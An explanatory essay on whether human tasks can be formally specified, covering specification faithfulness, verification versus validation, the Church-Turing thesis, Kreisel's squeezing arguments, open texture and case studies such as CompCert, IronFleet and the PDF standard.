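# Can Human Tasks Be Formally Specified, and How Can the Translation Be Checked?

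## What is a formal specification, and what would make it faithful?

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules of grammar and meaning, what a program, machine or AI system must do. Because the rules are exact, a computer can check whether a system's behavior satisfies the specification. Engineers have used such specifications to prove properties of an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library, and mathematicians use similar languages to state theorems. All of this work begins with a person or a machine translating what somebody wants, usually expressed in ordinary language, into the formal language.

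The task is what a person wants done, as that person understands it before anyone writes a formula. The intent is the set of behaviours the person would accept as doing the task. A behaviour can be an input and its output or, for a system that keeps running, a sequence of events. Formalisation is translating the informal statement into a formal one, and researchers call it autoformalisation when a machine does it.

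Even a very short request can leave the intent behind it unclear. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants every number that repeats removed entirely and expects 1, 3, 4. Each may know exactly what they want and still use the same sentence to ask for it. In other cases, part of the intent is unsettled because the person hasn't decided, for example, whether the order of the remaining numbers matters.

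Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks the specification against the intent. NASA gives its systems engineers a similar distinction in two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" But definitions of validation vary. Course slides from UC Irvine reproduce a 1984 definition by the software engineer Barry Boehm in which validation means checking finished software against its requirements, which leaves the requirements themselves unexamined. NASA's software guidance is closer to the sense that matters for formal specifications, because its definition of validation includes checking that the requirements define the right behaviours.

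### Sorting a list

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the first attempt at a specification is "the output is in increasing order". *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the program satisfies the specification and could be proved correct.

The usual repair is a second clause: the output contains the same items as the input, each as often. Neither clause is enough alone, since a program that returns its input untouched satisfies the second. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a 2019 chapter from a textbook on verified programming, combines them in one line of Coq, a proof assistant (a program in which people write mathematical proofs that the computer then checks):

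`∀ al, Permutation al (f al) ∧ sorted (f al)`

For every list `al`, the output `f al` is a rearrangement of `al`, and it is sorted.

The chapter says that "you can't prove that you have the right specification", so other requirements could still be missing. As a partial safeguard, it defines "sorted" twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing any two positions, and has the reader prove that the definitions are equivalent. That proof would expose a slip in one definition, but not a requirement missing from both. The second definition is also awkward to write, as a later edition, Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, explains. In Coq, a function that looks up an item must return something for every position, including position ten of a three-item list, so whoever writes the definition has to decide what it returns there, which the English phrase "any two items" leaves out.

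For bare numbers, the two clauses allow exactly one output, because one 5 is indistinguishable from another. But when a shop's orders are sorted by date, two orders from the same day can come out in either sequence, and both results satisfy the specification. If the shopkeeper entered the orders as they arrived and needs same-day orders to stay in that sequence, the specification is missing a clause requiring this property, which programmers call stability. *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas*, in the library documentation for Lean, another proof assistant, has separate theorems for three properties of Lean's merge sort: the output has the same items, it is in order, and items that compare as equal keep their original sequence. The theorem about order requires the comparison rule to be transitive and to hold in at least one direction for any two items, so it does not apply to a circular rule like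 the one in rock-paper-scissors.

None of these theorems limits time or memory either. The Princeton chapter discusses the efficiency of its sorting program but explicitly leaves it unproved. A program that took a century to sort a thousand names would satisfy every clause so far. Probably most people who ask for a sorted list would reject that program, but few would have thought to rule it out in advance.

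### Two inclusions

Write $I$ for the intent and $S$ for the set of behaviours that the specification allows. The specification is faithful when both of these hold:

$$S \subseteq I \quad \text{(every allowed behaviour is intended)}$$

$$I \subseteq S \quad \text{(every intended behaviour is allowed)}$$

Together they make the two sets equal. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct translation by this equality, typically between sets of input–output pairs.

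If the first inclusion fails, the specification is too weak, like the one that accepts the empty list. If the second fails, it is too strong. A small mistake can cause the second failure. Suppose the order clause requires each item to be strictly less than the next, when it should also allow equal items. The specification then forbids the correct answer for the list 1, 1. Because another clause requires the answer to keep the same items, the specification forbids every other answer for that list too. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call this condition infeasible in *DafnyCert*.

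A specification can also be too weak and too strong at once. Amster and colleagues give an example where the request is to remove the first element of an array. One index in the specification is wrong, so it requires the array without its last element. For the input [1, 2, 3], it allows the incorrect output [1, 2] and forbids the correct output [2, 3].

A vacuous specification is one that a system satisfies for a trivial reason. In the standard case, the specification has a condition that never arises. Every program satisfies "if the list has fewer than zero items, the output is in order." Such a specification allows every behavior, so it is too weak for any task on which a program can fail. It deserves its own name because a verifier will report success and the text can look demanding.

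Research papers use the same terms for specifications in conflicting ways. Dai and colleagues call a specification "sound" if every behaviour it allows is intended, and "complete" if it allows every intended behaviour. Lahiri reverses the terms, calling a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. A specification that is "sound but incomplete" is therefore too strong in the first paper and too weak in the second. "Strong" also has a second meaning. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. This property does not depend on the intent, so a computer can often check it without knowing what was intended, but it does not measure faithfulness. The mistaken specification for removing the front element is strong in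 their sense because it fixes a single output, even though that output is wrong. A faithful specification of a request for any shortest route between two towns is weak in their sense if several routes tie.

The two inclusions are exact, but nobody can compute them, because one of the two sets exists only in the mind of the person with the task. Dai and colleagues note that a solver can often decide whether two formulas are equivalent, but not whether a formula is equivalent to a request. When a request is ambiguous, they take the intent to be whatever reading the user has in mind. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, more cautiously use "faithful" for the intuitive notion of a correct translation and do not assume that a sentence has a single authoritative one. The two positions are compatible as long as the user has a settled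 reading. If the user has none, the inclusions apply only to the behaviours the user has a view on.

A specification is faithful if it matches what a person wants. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside AI models, uses "faithful" in an unrelated sense, to describe an explanation that matches how the model actually works.

### Five forms

Formal specifications vary widely in form. The five below also differ in how much they cover, and the choice among them depends partly on the resources each requires.

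- A test fixes the output for one input: `sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]`.
- A contract has conditions on a function's inputs (preconditions) and on its outputs (postconditions). In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the same-items clause for a sorted sequence `r` made from `s` is `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)`.
- A temporal-logic formula constrains a sequence of events over time: `G (request → F answer)`, or "whenever a request arrives, an answer arrives then or later".
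- A reward function gives behaviour a score: minus one point for each pair of neighbours in the wrong order.
- A theorem statement in a proof assistant is a claim that awaits a proof. The same-items theorem for Lean's merge sort reads `(l.mergeSort le).Perm l`.

Each form can be unfaithful. A test checks only the inputs it lists, so a program that has memorised the listed answers will pass. The temporal formula sets no deadline, so an answer satisfies it however late it arrives. A system that never receives a request also satisfies the formula, vacuously.

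The reward function ranks behaviours, whereas the other four divide them into allowed and disallowed. The nearest equivalent of the allowed set is the set of behaviours with the highest score, and the problem from the sorting example recurs here. An empty list has no neighbouring items in the wrong order, so it loses no points, and training a system to maximise this reward does not favour a sorted list over an empty one.

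Contracts are closer to how programmers talk, but they are still not easy to get right. Liu and colleagues work through one for the Java method that inserts an item into a list. In English, the contract is that if the position is valid, the inserted item is at that position afterwards. The position just past the last item is valid for insertion, since that is how one adds to the end of a list. A translation that requires the position to be less than the list's size is too weak because it omits this case. Another of their candidate translations handles positions correctly but crashes when the inserted item is Java's null value, because it compares items in a way that null does not support.

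An input and an output may not be enough to describe the behaviour of an AI system that acts in the world. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) defines a specification over the trace of events so far and the current state of the world. The specification determines which event the system may produce next. It can require that the evidence behind an action is still current and that an authorising event has taken place.

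### What a proof leaves out

A verifier takes two formal objects, a program and a specification, and tries to prove that the program satisfies the specification on every permitted input. Someone must translate the original request into the specification beforehand, and the verifier does not check that translation because the request is not one of its inputs.

A benchmark by Amster and colleagues includes 182 pairs of an English description and a Dafny contract in which one side was deliberately altered so that the two no longer match. All 182 still pass verification, so a successful verification does not show whether a contract matches its description. The underlying collection was designed so that these pairs would pass, which means the figure does not estimate how often real specifications are wrong.

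Proof assistants are in the same position. Lean's reference manual acknowledges this by distinguishing whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem statement means. It then describes four increasingly strict checks. The first is a mark in the editor that appears when Lean accepts the proof. The second lists the axioms the proof depends on, which exposes steps that somebody assumed without proving. The third replays the stored proof through Lean's core checker. The fourth is for proofs that may come from an attacker. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a tool builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that the proved statement is the one in the file. All four checks assume that the formal statement is the right one. The fourth comes closest to testing that assumption, but it only compares one formal statement with another.

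The gap has appeared in serious systems. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system in which several machines keep copies of the same data. Its program was written to carry out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues, who were studying faults in verified systems, disabled the code that discards repeated requests, the program still passed verification.

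IronFleet's original program was fine because its programmers knew what such a system is for and included a safeguard that their specification did not require. A weak specification does little harm when the programmer shares the intent behind it. Language models offer a weaker version of this protection. A model trained on a great deal of human code will nearly always write a real sorting function when told to sort, but its training helps less when a requirement is specific to one company or user. And a system that generates programs until one passes the verifier may accept any program the specification fails to rule out.

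Lahiri argues that human review now catches fewer of these errors, because AI tools produce code faster than people can review it and the code looks right even when it is wrong. Formal verification is an attractive response, especially as machines take over writing proofs. But Dai and colleagues observe that if a model also writes the specification, this only moves the problem of trust there. In the extreme case, a person types a request in English and a machine returns a specification, a program and a proof. The verifier can confirm that the proof shows the program meets the specification, but only the person can judge whether the specification matches the request, and to do that they have to be able to read it.

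## Can an informal concept ever be shown to match a formal one?

Some informal concepts, unlike the intent behind a single request, belong to a community that has used them for decades or centuries. Logicians have tried to prove that a formal definition of such a concept covers exactly the same cases as the informal one. The best-known attempt concerns calculation.

In the early 1930s, mathematicians had a working idea of an effective method, a calculation such as long multiplication that anyone could do by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, produce its result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, be doable in principle by a human with paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity. This account is informal because it does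 not define what counts as insight.

Mathematicians needed something sharper because of what David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann in 1928 called the main problem of mathematical logic, which was to find an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") is provable. Producing a method that people recognise would be enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires an exact account of what a method is.

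In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently gave formal accounts of an effective method and used them to argue that no such method can decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. Turing described an imaginary machine with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols, one square at a time, on a paper tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that has an effective method. The converse is easy to show, since a person can follow a Turing machine's program by rote. The thesis is about what a human clerk could do with unlimited time and paper, so it leaves open whether some physical device could do more.

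Calculus contains an older success. Informally, a function is continuous if its graph has no breaks, or if a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. The modern definition of continuity at a point $a$ is:

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\ \exists \delta > 0\ \forall x\ \big(|x-a|<\delta \rightarrow |f(x)-f(a)|<\varepsilon\big)$$

Under the formal definition, a function $f$ is continuous at $a$ if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that every input within $\delta$ of $a$ gives an output within $\varepsilon$ of $f(a)$. This is close to the informal idea that small changes in input produce small changes in output, but it fits the idea of a graph without breaks less well. The function $\sin(1/x)$, with the value 0 at $x = 0$, takes every value between any two of its values, so in one sense it never skips anything, yet the definition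 makes it discontinuous at 0. There are also functions that are continuous everywhere but have no slope at any point, so no pen could trace their graphs. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, counts these among the "monsters" that mathematicians faced before such notions had rigorous definitions. Mathematicians today don't treat either case as a counterexample to the definition, although each conflicts with something people might have meant by "continuous".

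### Evidence for the Church-Turing thesis

Every effectively calculable function that anyone has examined has turned out to be Turing-computable. This is good evidence that the two concepts match, but an earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions, which date from 1923, also looked promising for a while. These are roughly the functions that a program can compute if the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. They include addition, multiplication and powers. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rote but that is not primitive recursive.

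Church also cited the agreement between two of his own definitions, which looked very different but picked out the same functions. Turing's definition and several later ones agreed with them too. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that agreement doesn't rule out a systematic error. If all the definitions share a mistaken assumption, they will agree and all be wrong, just as two equivalent definitions of "sorted" can omit the same requirement.

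Turing's main argument was more direct. He listed the limits of a person calculating: they can recognise only so many kinds of symbol, see only so many squares of paper at once and move their attention only so far in one step, and only a finite number of their states of mind matter. He then showed that a Turing machine can imitate any calculation done within these limits. The remaining question is whether the list is right. Kurt Gödel, who had called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt", later objected that a mind develops as it works, so the number of its states might grow without limit.

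In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich proved a version of Church's thesis from four axioms about step-by-step computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a proof will convince only someone who accepts that the axioms correctly describe effective calculation, which is another unproved thesis of the same sort. The axioms still help, because anyone who doubts the conclusion now has to reject at least one of them. The result also has a limited scope. In *Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true*, Gurevich (2019) regards the original thesis as proved for the algorithms people had in mind in the 1930s, but argues that the notion of an algorithm has changed since then.

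### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Kreisel found a way to establish an exact match while assuming much less about the informal concept. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the general pattern. Let $C$ be the set of things that fall under the informal concept. Find an exact set $N$, narrow enough that everything in it clearly belongs to $C$, and an exact set $W$, wide enough that it clearly includes all of $C$:

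$$N \subseteq C \subseteq W$$

This alone is unremarkable. Smith's example is the word "tall", as applied to men. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet, but people can disagree about many of the heights in between. If someone can prove that $W \subseteq N$, however, all three sets are the same. This would give the same pair of inclusions that makes a specification faithful, with $C$ in place of the intent.

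Kreisel applied the method to logical validity in a paper published in 1967. An argument is valid, informally, if its form guarantees a true conclusion whenever its premises are true. For arguments in first-order logic, his reasoning has three premises:

1. If an argument is derivable, it is valid. A derivation is a chain of steps that follow fixed rules, such as the rule that takes "everything is red" to "this is red". If every rule preserves truth, so does the chain.
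2. If an argument is valid, it has no set-theoretic countermodel. A countermodel is a reinterpretation, over some set of objects, that makes the premises true and the conclusion false.
3. If an argument has no set-theoretic countermodel, it is derivable. This is the completeness theorem, which Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation.

For example, a countermodel shows that the argument "some F are G, and some G are H, so some F are H" is invalid. Let F be the even numbers, G the multiples of three and H the odd numbers. Both premises are true, since six is an even multiple of three and nine is an odd multiple of three, but the conclusion is false because no even number is odd.

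Together, the premises imply that the derivable arguments, the valid arguments and the arguments with no set-theoretic countermodel are the same, because derivable arguments are valid, valid arguments have no such countermodel, and arguments with no such countermodel are derivable. Only the last premise, the completeness theorem, is purely mathematical. A routine proof shows that a chain of truth-preserving steps preserves truth, but accepting each rule is a judgement about validity. According to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021), Kreisel assumed that his readers already accepted the rules. The premise that valid arguments have no set-theoretic countermodels is also a judgement, but it is hard to reject because Kreisel took validity to mean truth in all structures, including those built from sets.

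The conclusion is not trivial, because "all structures" may include more than sets. On the most common reading of Kreisel, these structures include collections too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. An argument with no countermodel among the sets might still fail in one of these larger structures. The completeness theorem rules this out because it guarantees that such an argument has a derivation, and derivations preserve truth in every structure.

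What the squeeze establishes also depends on how much the informal concept has already been sharpened. Smith asks whether "the cup contains some water" validly implies that the cup contains some H₂O molecules, and whether every statement follows from a contradiction. He thinks the ordinary idea of validity settles neither question, while Kreisel's version settles both. Kreisel's version allows "water" to be reinterpreted, so the inference about the cup is invalid, and no structure makes a contradiction true, so every statement follows from one. Smith therefore distinguishes three levels: a jumble of untutored ideas, a partly sharpened informal concept, and a formal definition. The squeeze connects only the second and third. Kreisel denied that validity was vague before his argument, but he had in mind the reasoning of mathematicians, whose usage is more uniform than everyday speech.

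Someone who makes the informal concept precise in a different way can reach a different result. Dean and Kurokawa quote the logician Stephen Read, who observed that anyone who rejects classical logic can run the same argument with the rules they prefer, as long as those rules have their own completeness theorem. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, add that the argument doesn't single out one informal notion of validity. This matters less for a specification, where only the allowed cases count, than for a philosopher who wants to know what "valid" means.

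### Squeezing Church's thesis

In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith (2010) tries the method on calculation. His narrow set is the recursive functions, which are the functions Turing machines compute. For the wide set, he needs exact conditions that every rote procedure meets. Turing's machine is too restrictive for this because its tape has a fixed shape, whereas people doing sums by hand can add and discard sheets of paper.

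Smith instead uses conditions based on work by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii in the 1950s. The procedure has a finite alphabet and a finite list of instructions. Its symbols sit in a network of cells, with a limit on how many neighbours each cell can have. The network can have almost any layout, and the layout can change during the calculation. Each step changes only one patch of the network, up to a maximum size, and the next patch must lie within a maximum distance of the last. These limits can be as large as one likes, but they must stay fixed while the procedure runs.

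Smith thinks the conditions are so generous that no rote procedure could break them. To break them by using infinitely many basic symbols, for instance, a procedure would need a person to tell apart symbols that differ by arbitrarily small amounts. A theorem then shows that any function computed by a procedure that meets the conditions is recursive. Smith considers this argument a proof by ordinary standards. Mathematicians already accept a proof that every recursive function is calculable, even though "calculable" is an informal notion.

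Bringsjord and Sundar G., in *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, reject the argument. One of them also holds that the thesis is false because human minds can compute things that no Turing machine can. This seems a weak objection to Turing's thesis, which covers only rote work. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, imagines a person who "just knows" the values of an uncomputable function and points out that, on Turing's account, this person isn't computing them.

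Rescorla raises a more troublesome objection of his own to analyses based on Turing's work in general. Turing's constraints apply only to how a person doing sums handles numerals, not to which number each numeral stands for. For some sets of numbers, such as the code numbers of the theorems of arithmetic, no program can decide membership. But one could invent a notation that uses rows of strokes, in which rows of even length name the members of such a set and rows of odd length name all the other numbers. Anyone given a number in this notation could decide whether it belongs to the set by checking whether the row has an even length. To exclude this trick, one has to require that the notation itself be computable, but computability is what the analysis was meant to explain.

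The objection seems to carry over to Smith's squeeze. He requires finite instructions for writing the input into the workspace, but a person can't apply instructions to a number until someone has written it in some notation. If Smith's conditions allow every notation, some functions that meet them are not recursive, and the final theorem fails. If they prescribe ordinary numerals, the theorem holds, but Smith has to argue that this restriction leaves out nothing calculable. That is plausible, and Rescorla himself accepts Church's thesis, but the proof then depends on one more judgement about the informal concept.

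Turing did not think his thesis could be proved mathematically. In 1954 he described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". He compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which people understand well enough until they have to discuss tomatoes with a greengrocer or viruses with a microbiologist.

### Replacing a concept

If formalising a concept partly defines it, asking whether the result matches the original may be the wrong question. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took this view in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. Since the old concept has no exact boundary, he thought one could ask only whether the new one is satisfactory, and he gave four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it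 in most uses, have exact rules, be fruitful (support many general laws or theorems), and be as simple as the other criteria permit. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which had once covered whales, with a narrower one that was less similar to ordinary usage but supported more generalisations.

Infinite collections are a good test of Carnap's view. Shapiro describes two old principles about size, that a part is smaller than the whole and that two collections are the same size exactly when their members pair off one to one. The principles agree for finite collections but conflict over the whole numbers and the even numbers. The even numbers are a part of the whole numbers, yet 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on. Georg Cantor's theory keeps the pairing principle and drops the one about parts. Paolo Mancosu has shown that a consistent theory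 can do the reverse, though Shapiro finds it less elegant and somewhat ad hoc. No consistent theory could match everything people believed about size, so the choice between these two has to rest on criteria like fruitfulness and simplicity.

In 1936 the logician Emil Post criticised Church for presenting his proposal as a definition. Post considered it a working hypothesis, and he thought that calling it a definition would blind people to the need to keep verifying it. The same danger exists whenever the writer of a specification regards it as a replacement for the original request. A mathematician may be free to drop part of an old concept to get better theorems, but a tidier concept of overtime is no use to someone who asked for a payroll program if it pays the wrong people.

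### Deciding new cases

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann identified another obstacle in 1945. He called it open texture, meaning that the past use of a concept may not settle how it applies to a new case. Shapiro's *Open Texture and Analyticity* discusses Waismann's example of an animal next door that looks like a cat but one day grows to a gigantic size. Nothing speakers have said or done so far determines whether it is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. In *Open Texture*, Margalit gives Waismann's reason, which is that nobody can envisage every situation in which a term might apply, so no set of rules covers them all. The hard cases for an open-textured word tend to come as a surprise, unlike the borderline cases of "tall", which everyone knows about. People had no trouble with the word "mother" until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another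 to carry the pregnancy and a third to raise the child.

Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were exempt. Shapiro disagrees, and one of his examples is the polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. According to Leonhard Euler's formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some mathematicians denied that a frame is a proper polyhedron, while others accepted it and looked for a more general formula. Shapiro thinks there was no fact about whether the ancient concept included frames, so mathematicians had to decide.

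He argues that computability was also open-textured in the 1930s. For inputs as small as 5 and 5, computing Ackermann's function would take more particles than the universe contains, and some early participants in the debate denied that such functions were computable. It was also not settled what an algorithm should do when a function has no value for an input. On the modern definition, the algorithm gives no output and may run forever. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley think that it should instead stop and register that there is no value. The choice affects which functions count as computable. For example, one function has the value 1 for every program that eventually stops and no value for any other program. It is computable on the modern definition, because an algorithm can run the program and output 1 if it stops. Oliver and Smiley's definition makes it uncomputable, because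 registering the missing values would require deciding which programs never stop, and Turing's work shows that no algorithm can do that.

H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into the philosophy of law in the 1950s and 1960s. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra in which a judge has to choose. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's application can be unclear even in the core. A working military truck that veterans want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial is undoubtedly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to cover it.

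Suppose a programmer has to write Hart's rule for an automatic gate, and defines a vehicle as anything motorized that weighs over 50 kilograms. This determines whether the gate admits electric wheelchairs, ambulances and delivery robots, even if the programmer never thought of them. A judge would have decided the same questions later, when a particular case arose, and would have considered the rule's purpose. The formal version is exact, but some of its content comes from the programmer, and nobody can check that part against the council's intention because the council had none about these cases.

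### When a squeeze is available

A squeeze requires an informal concept that people have already sharpened enough to agree on some general principles about it. It also requires one exact condition that is clearly sufficient for the concept, another that is clearly necessary, and a theorem that whatever meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one. Validity and calculability meet these requirements partly because they apply to formulas and to functions on numbers, which are mathematical objects that theorems can be about. Both are also idealised, because people had already decided that validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are relevant to the conclusion, and that calculability doesn't depend on how long the calculation takes.

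Sorting a list of numbers comes close, because the formal clauses follow almost directly from a careful description in English. Most everyday tasks are more like "tall". Suppose someone asks for a good summary of a report. One clearly necessary condition is being shorter than the report. A clearly sufficient one is harder to find, apart from being identical to a summary the person has already approved. Nearly every summary anyone would write meets the first condition but not the second, and no theorem connects the two, because no mathematical theory covers what makes a summary useful to a particular reader. A program can still reject a summary that is longer than the report and accept one the person has approved before, but someone has to read the rest.

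## Which systems have exact specifications, and what do they have in common?

Some complex software has a formal specification that experts accept. The best-known examples are compilers, which translate programs into machine code; cryptographic libraries; parsers, which identify the structure of a file or message; and microkernels, small operating-system cores that manage memory and let programs communicate. Nobody has a full formal specification of a web browser or a word processor.

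Several of the successes have been used in real systems. In *Proofs in the Wild* (2024), Mike Dodds, a scientist at the contract research company Galois, describes drone software built on the verified microkernel seL4 that flew an unmanned helicopter and withstood a staged attack. He also lists proofs for Amazon's cryptographic library, which he thinks may be the most heavily used verified code ever. But the field is small. Dodds guesses, with low confidence, that American industry employs fewer than 1,000 engineers who focus on proofs. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) that people still disagree about whether verification can spread beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects.

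### Expensive or impossible

In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Dodds separates systems that would be expensive to verify from systems that nobody today would know how to verify. His example of the first kind is GCC, a widely used compiler. Verifying it would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to go about it because Xavier Leroy and others have already verified a C compiler, CompCert. Even small verified systems take a lot of labour. Wayne writes in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that the IronFleet team took 3.7 person-years to write 5,000 lines of verified code, or about four lines a day.

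Dodds argues that even a team with unlimited money couldn't start proving a browser correct, because nobody can say formally what a browser is. He thinks there is reason to believe that, outside a few domains, no precise and coherent specification is possible. He doesn't prove this, and when he discusses particular cases he says only that a specification seems impossible today. His judgement comes from often trying to write specifications with clients, and better tools or more agreement about what the systems should do could overturn it.

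Dodds expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then be unable to continue, because the remaining systems have no specifications.

### Five features of specifiable systems

Dodds lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications often have.

They are mathematically clean, meaning that a fairly simple collection of mathematical notions is enough to write them. Wayne sums up the specification of CompCert as a promise that it will never miscompile. For every source program $p$ whose meaning the C language defines, this amounts to

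$$\text{behaviours}(\text{compile}(p)) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(p)$$

A correct compiler produces machine code that does only what the source program permits. For a browser, the closest thing to a complete specification may be a set of user stories, which are short descriptions of what someone wants to do, such as return to the page they were reading a minute ago. User stories are very hard to express formally.

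They are also easy to reason about, so people can learn something about a system from its specification without examining the system. For example, the compiler for the programming language Rust checks how programs use memory, so anyone who receives a program written in the safe part of Rust knows that it won't make memory errors, whatever else it does. By contrast, some of Dodds's clients have given him a 7,000-page requirements document in semi-structured prose. When his team found that a client's system didn't match its document, the client might reply that the difference didn't matter.

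An encapsulated system has a clear boundary, and its specification describes what happens at that boundary. For example, programs make requests to a microkernel through a fixed set of operations. To prove that secret data never reaches a less secure program, engineers label the data with security levels, model each operation in logic and show that no operation lets this happen. A logging system has a much vaguer boundary. Wayne takes the requirement "all messages are logged" and asks whether it covers messages that never reach the system, and whether it still applies if the server is destroyed halfway through or the storage medium loses data.

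The designers and users of a system also have to agree that it should match the specification. They have little choice with encryption, because two people whose software computes different functions can't read each other's messages. Users of a word processor may disagree about whether pasted text should keep its old formatting.

Finally, a good specification changes little when the system does. A programmer can rewrite an encryption routine to run faster on a new processor without changing the function it must compute. By contrast, a browser's developers keep adding features, each with new behaviour to specify.

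Dodds drew up the list by looking at successes, so we should expect them to fit it. His 2024 slides had only four features, without encapsulation. The list also makes the successes sound easier than they were. Cerberus, an accurate formal model of the C language, took several person-years of building, testing and discussion. Programs of the same kind can also differ in whether they have exact specifications. Parsers are among the successes, but a parser needs a definition of the files it should accept, and nobody has managed to write a satisfactory one for one of the world's most common file formats.

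### The case of PDF

PDF, the Portable Document Format, seems like it should be easy to specify because it has a maintained international standard, ISO 32000. The current version is 1,000 pages of English. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* puts the number of PDF viewers at about 60. The committee took over nine years to write PDF 2.0, published it in 2017 and issued an update three years later.

When a PDF doesn't open, people tend to blame the PDF reader, not the program that produced the file. Every reader therefore goes beyond the standard and tries to repair broken files, and each does it slightly differently. pypdf's *Robustness and strict=False*, part of the documentation for a PDF library, compares this to fixing a broken line of Python, `function (foo, bar):`. The programmer may have wanted to define a function with two inputs or to store a pair of values under the name `function`,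 and either repair is reasonable. The library's strict mode reports an error, while its forgiving mode logs a warning and tries to read the file anyway.

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, funded a programme called SafeDocs to make documents safer to open. According to the PDF Association, the industry body that supports the PDF standard, its philosophy was to treat all valid inputs as a formal language and build programs that recognise that language. Galois spent several years on PDF and created DaeDaLus, a language for writing exact definitions of file formats.

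The attempt exposed an ambiguity that had been in PDF since its first version in 1993. A small image embedded in a page has a list of properties, each with a full name and an abbreviation, such as Width and W. The standard didn't define what to do if a file gives both with different values. The Galois team noticed this because they wanted to shorten their definition by treating the two names as one. They made a test file with eight images, six of which have an incorrect entry under a full name, and opened it in six prominent viewers. A viewer that always used the abbreviations would have shown eight identical images. The viewers displayed the file differently from each other, and viewers also didn't handle all the properties in the same way.

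The committee could reasonably have declared such files invalid, used the last value, or always preferred the full name. It decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. As with the question of whether a picture frame is a polyhedron, earlier usage had left the case open and somebody had to decide it. The Galois team thinks the best amendment usually balances how existing viewers behave against how simple the rule is.

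Another SafeDocs project turned much of the standard into machine-readable tables, known as the Arlington PDF Model. Wyatt (2021), in *SafeDocs' latest research into securing PDF*, reports that the tables covered 514 kinds of object, 3,551 keys and array elements, and over 5,000 rules. Work on the model led to several changes in PDF 2.0, some to correct errors and others to match what software already did. But the PDF Association's *Arlington PDF Model* says that the tables don't replace the prose standard and that developers must use the two together.

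Even the test data for SafeDocs required decisions about what counts as a valid PDF. *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (2022) used 100,001 "good" files and 100,001 "bad" ones that format experts had sorted. The good files included some that broke the rules but had only one possible correction. *Topological Differential Testing* (2020) describes a smaller exercise in which organisers judged 82 of 120 test files non-compliant, using a "de facto" definition that they had worked out from a collection of existing files. The organisers had designed most of the 120 files to break the rules, so the result is little guide to how common invalid PDFs are. Running a file through a parser doesn't settle whether it is valid either. Robinson points out in *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers* (2020) that both the parser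 and the standard may contain mistakes.

Some disagreements arise even when a file breaks no rule. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes 25 ways to make a PDF whose extracted text differs from what a person sees on the page. Each worked on at least one of 16 PDF-processing tools. In one example, the page shows six items in rows, but the file stores them column by column, so a program that follows the stored order gets them in the wrong sequence. The standard doesn't require the stored order to match the visible one.

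At the end of the project, Dodds thought Galois's formal specification of PDF had failed both to describe how real PDF readers behave and to characterise correct behaviour. He says, without giving a count, that in a large collection of PDFs some are clearly good and some clearly malicious, but for the majority nobody can tell which they are.

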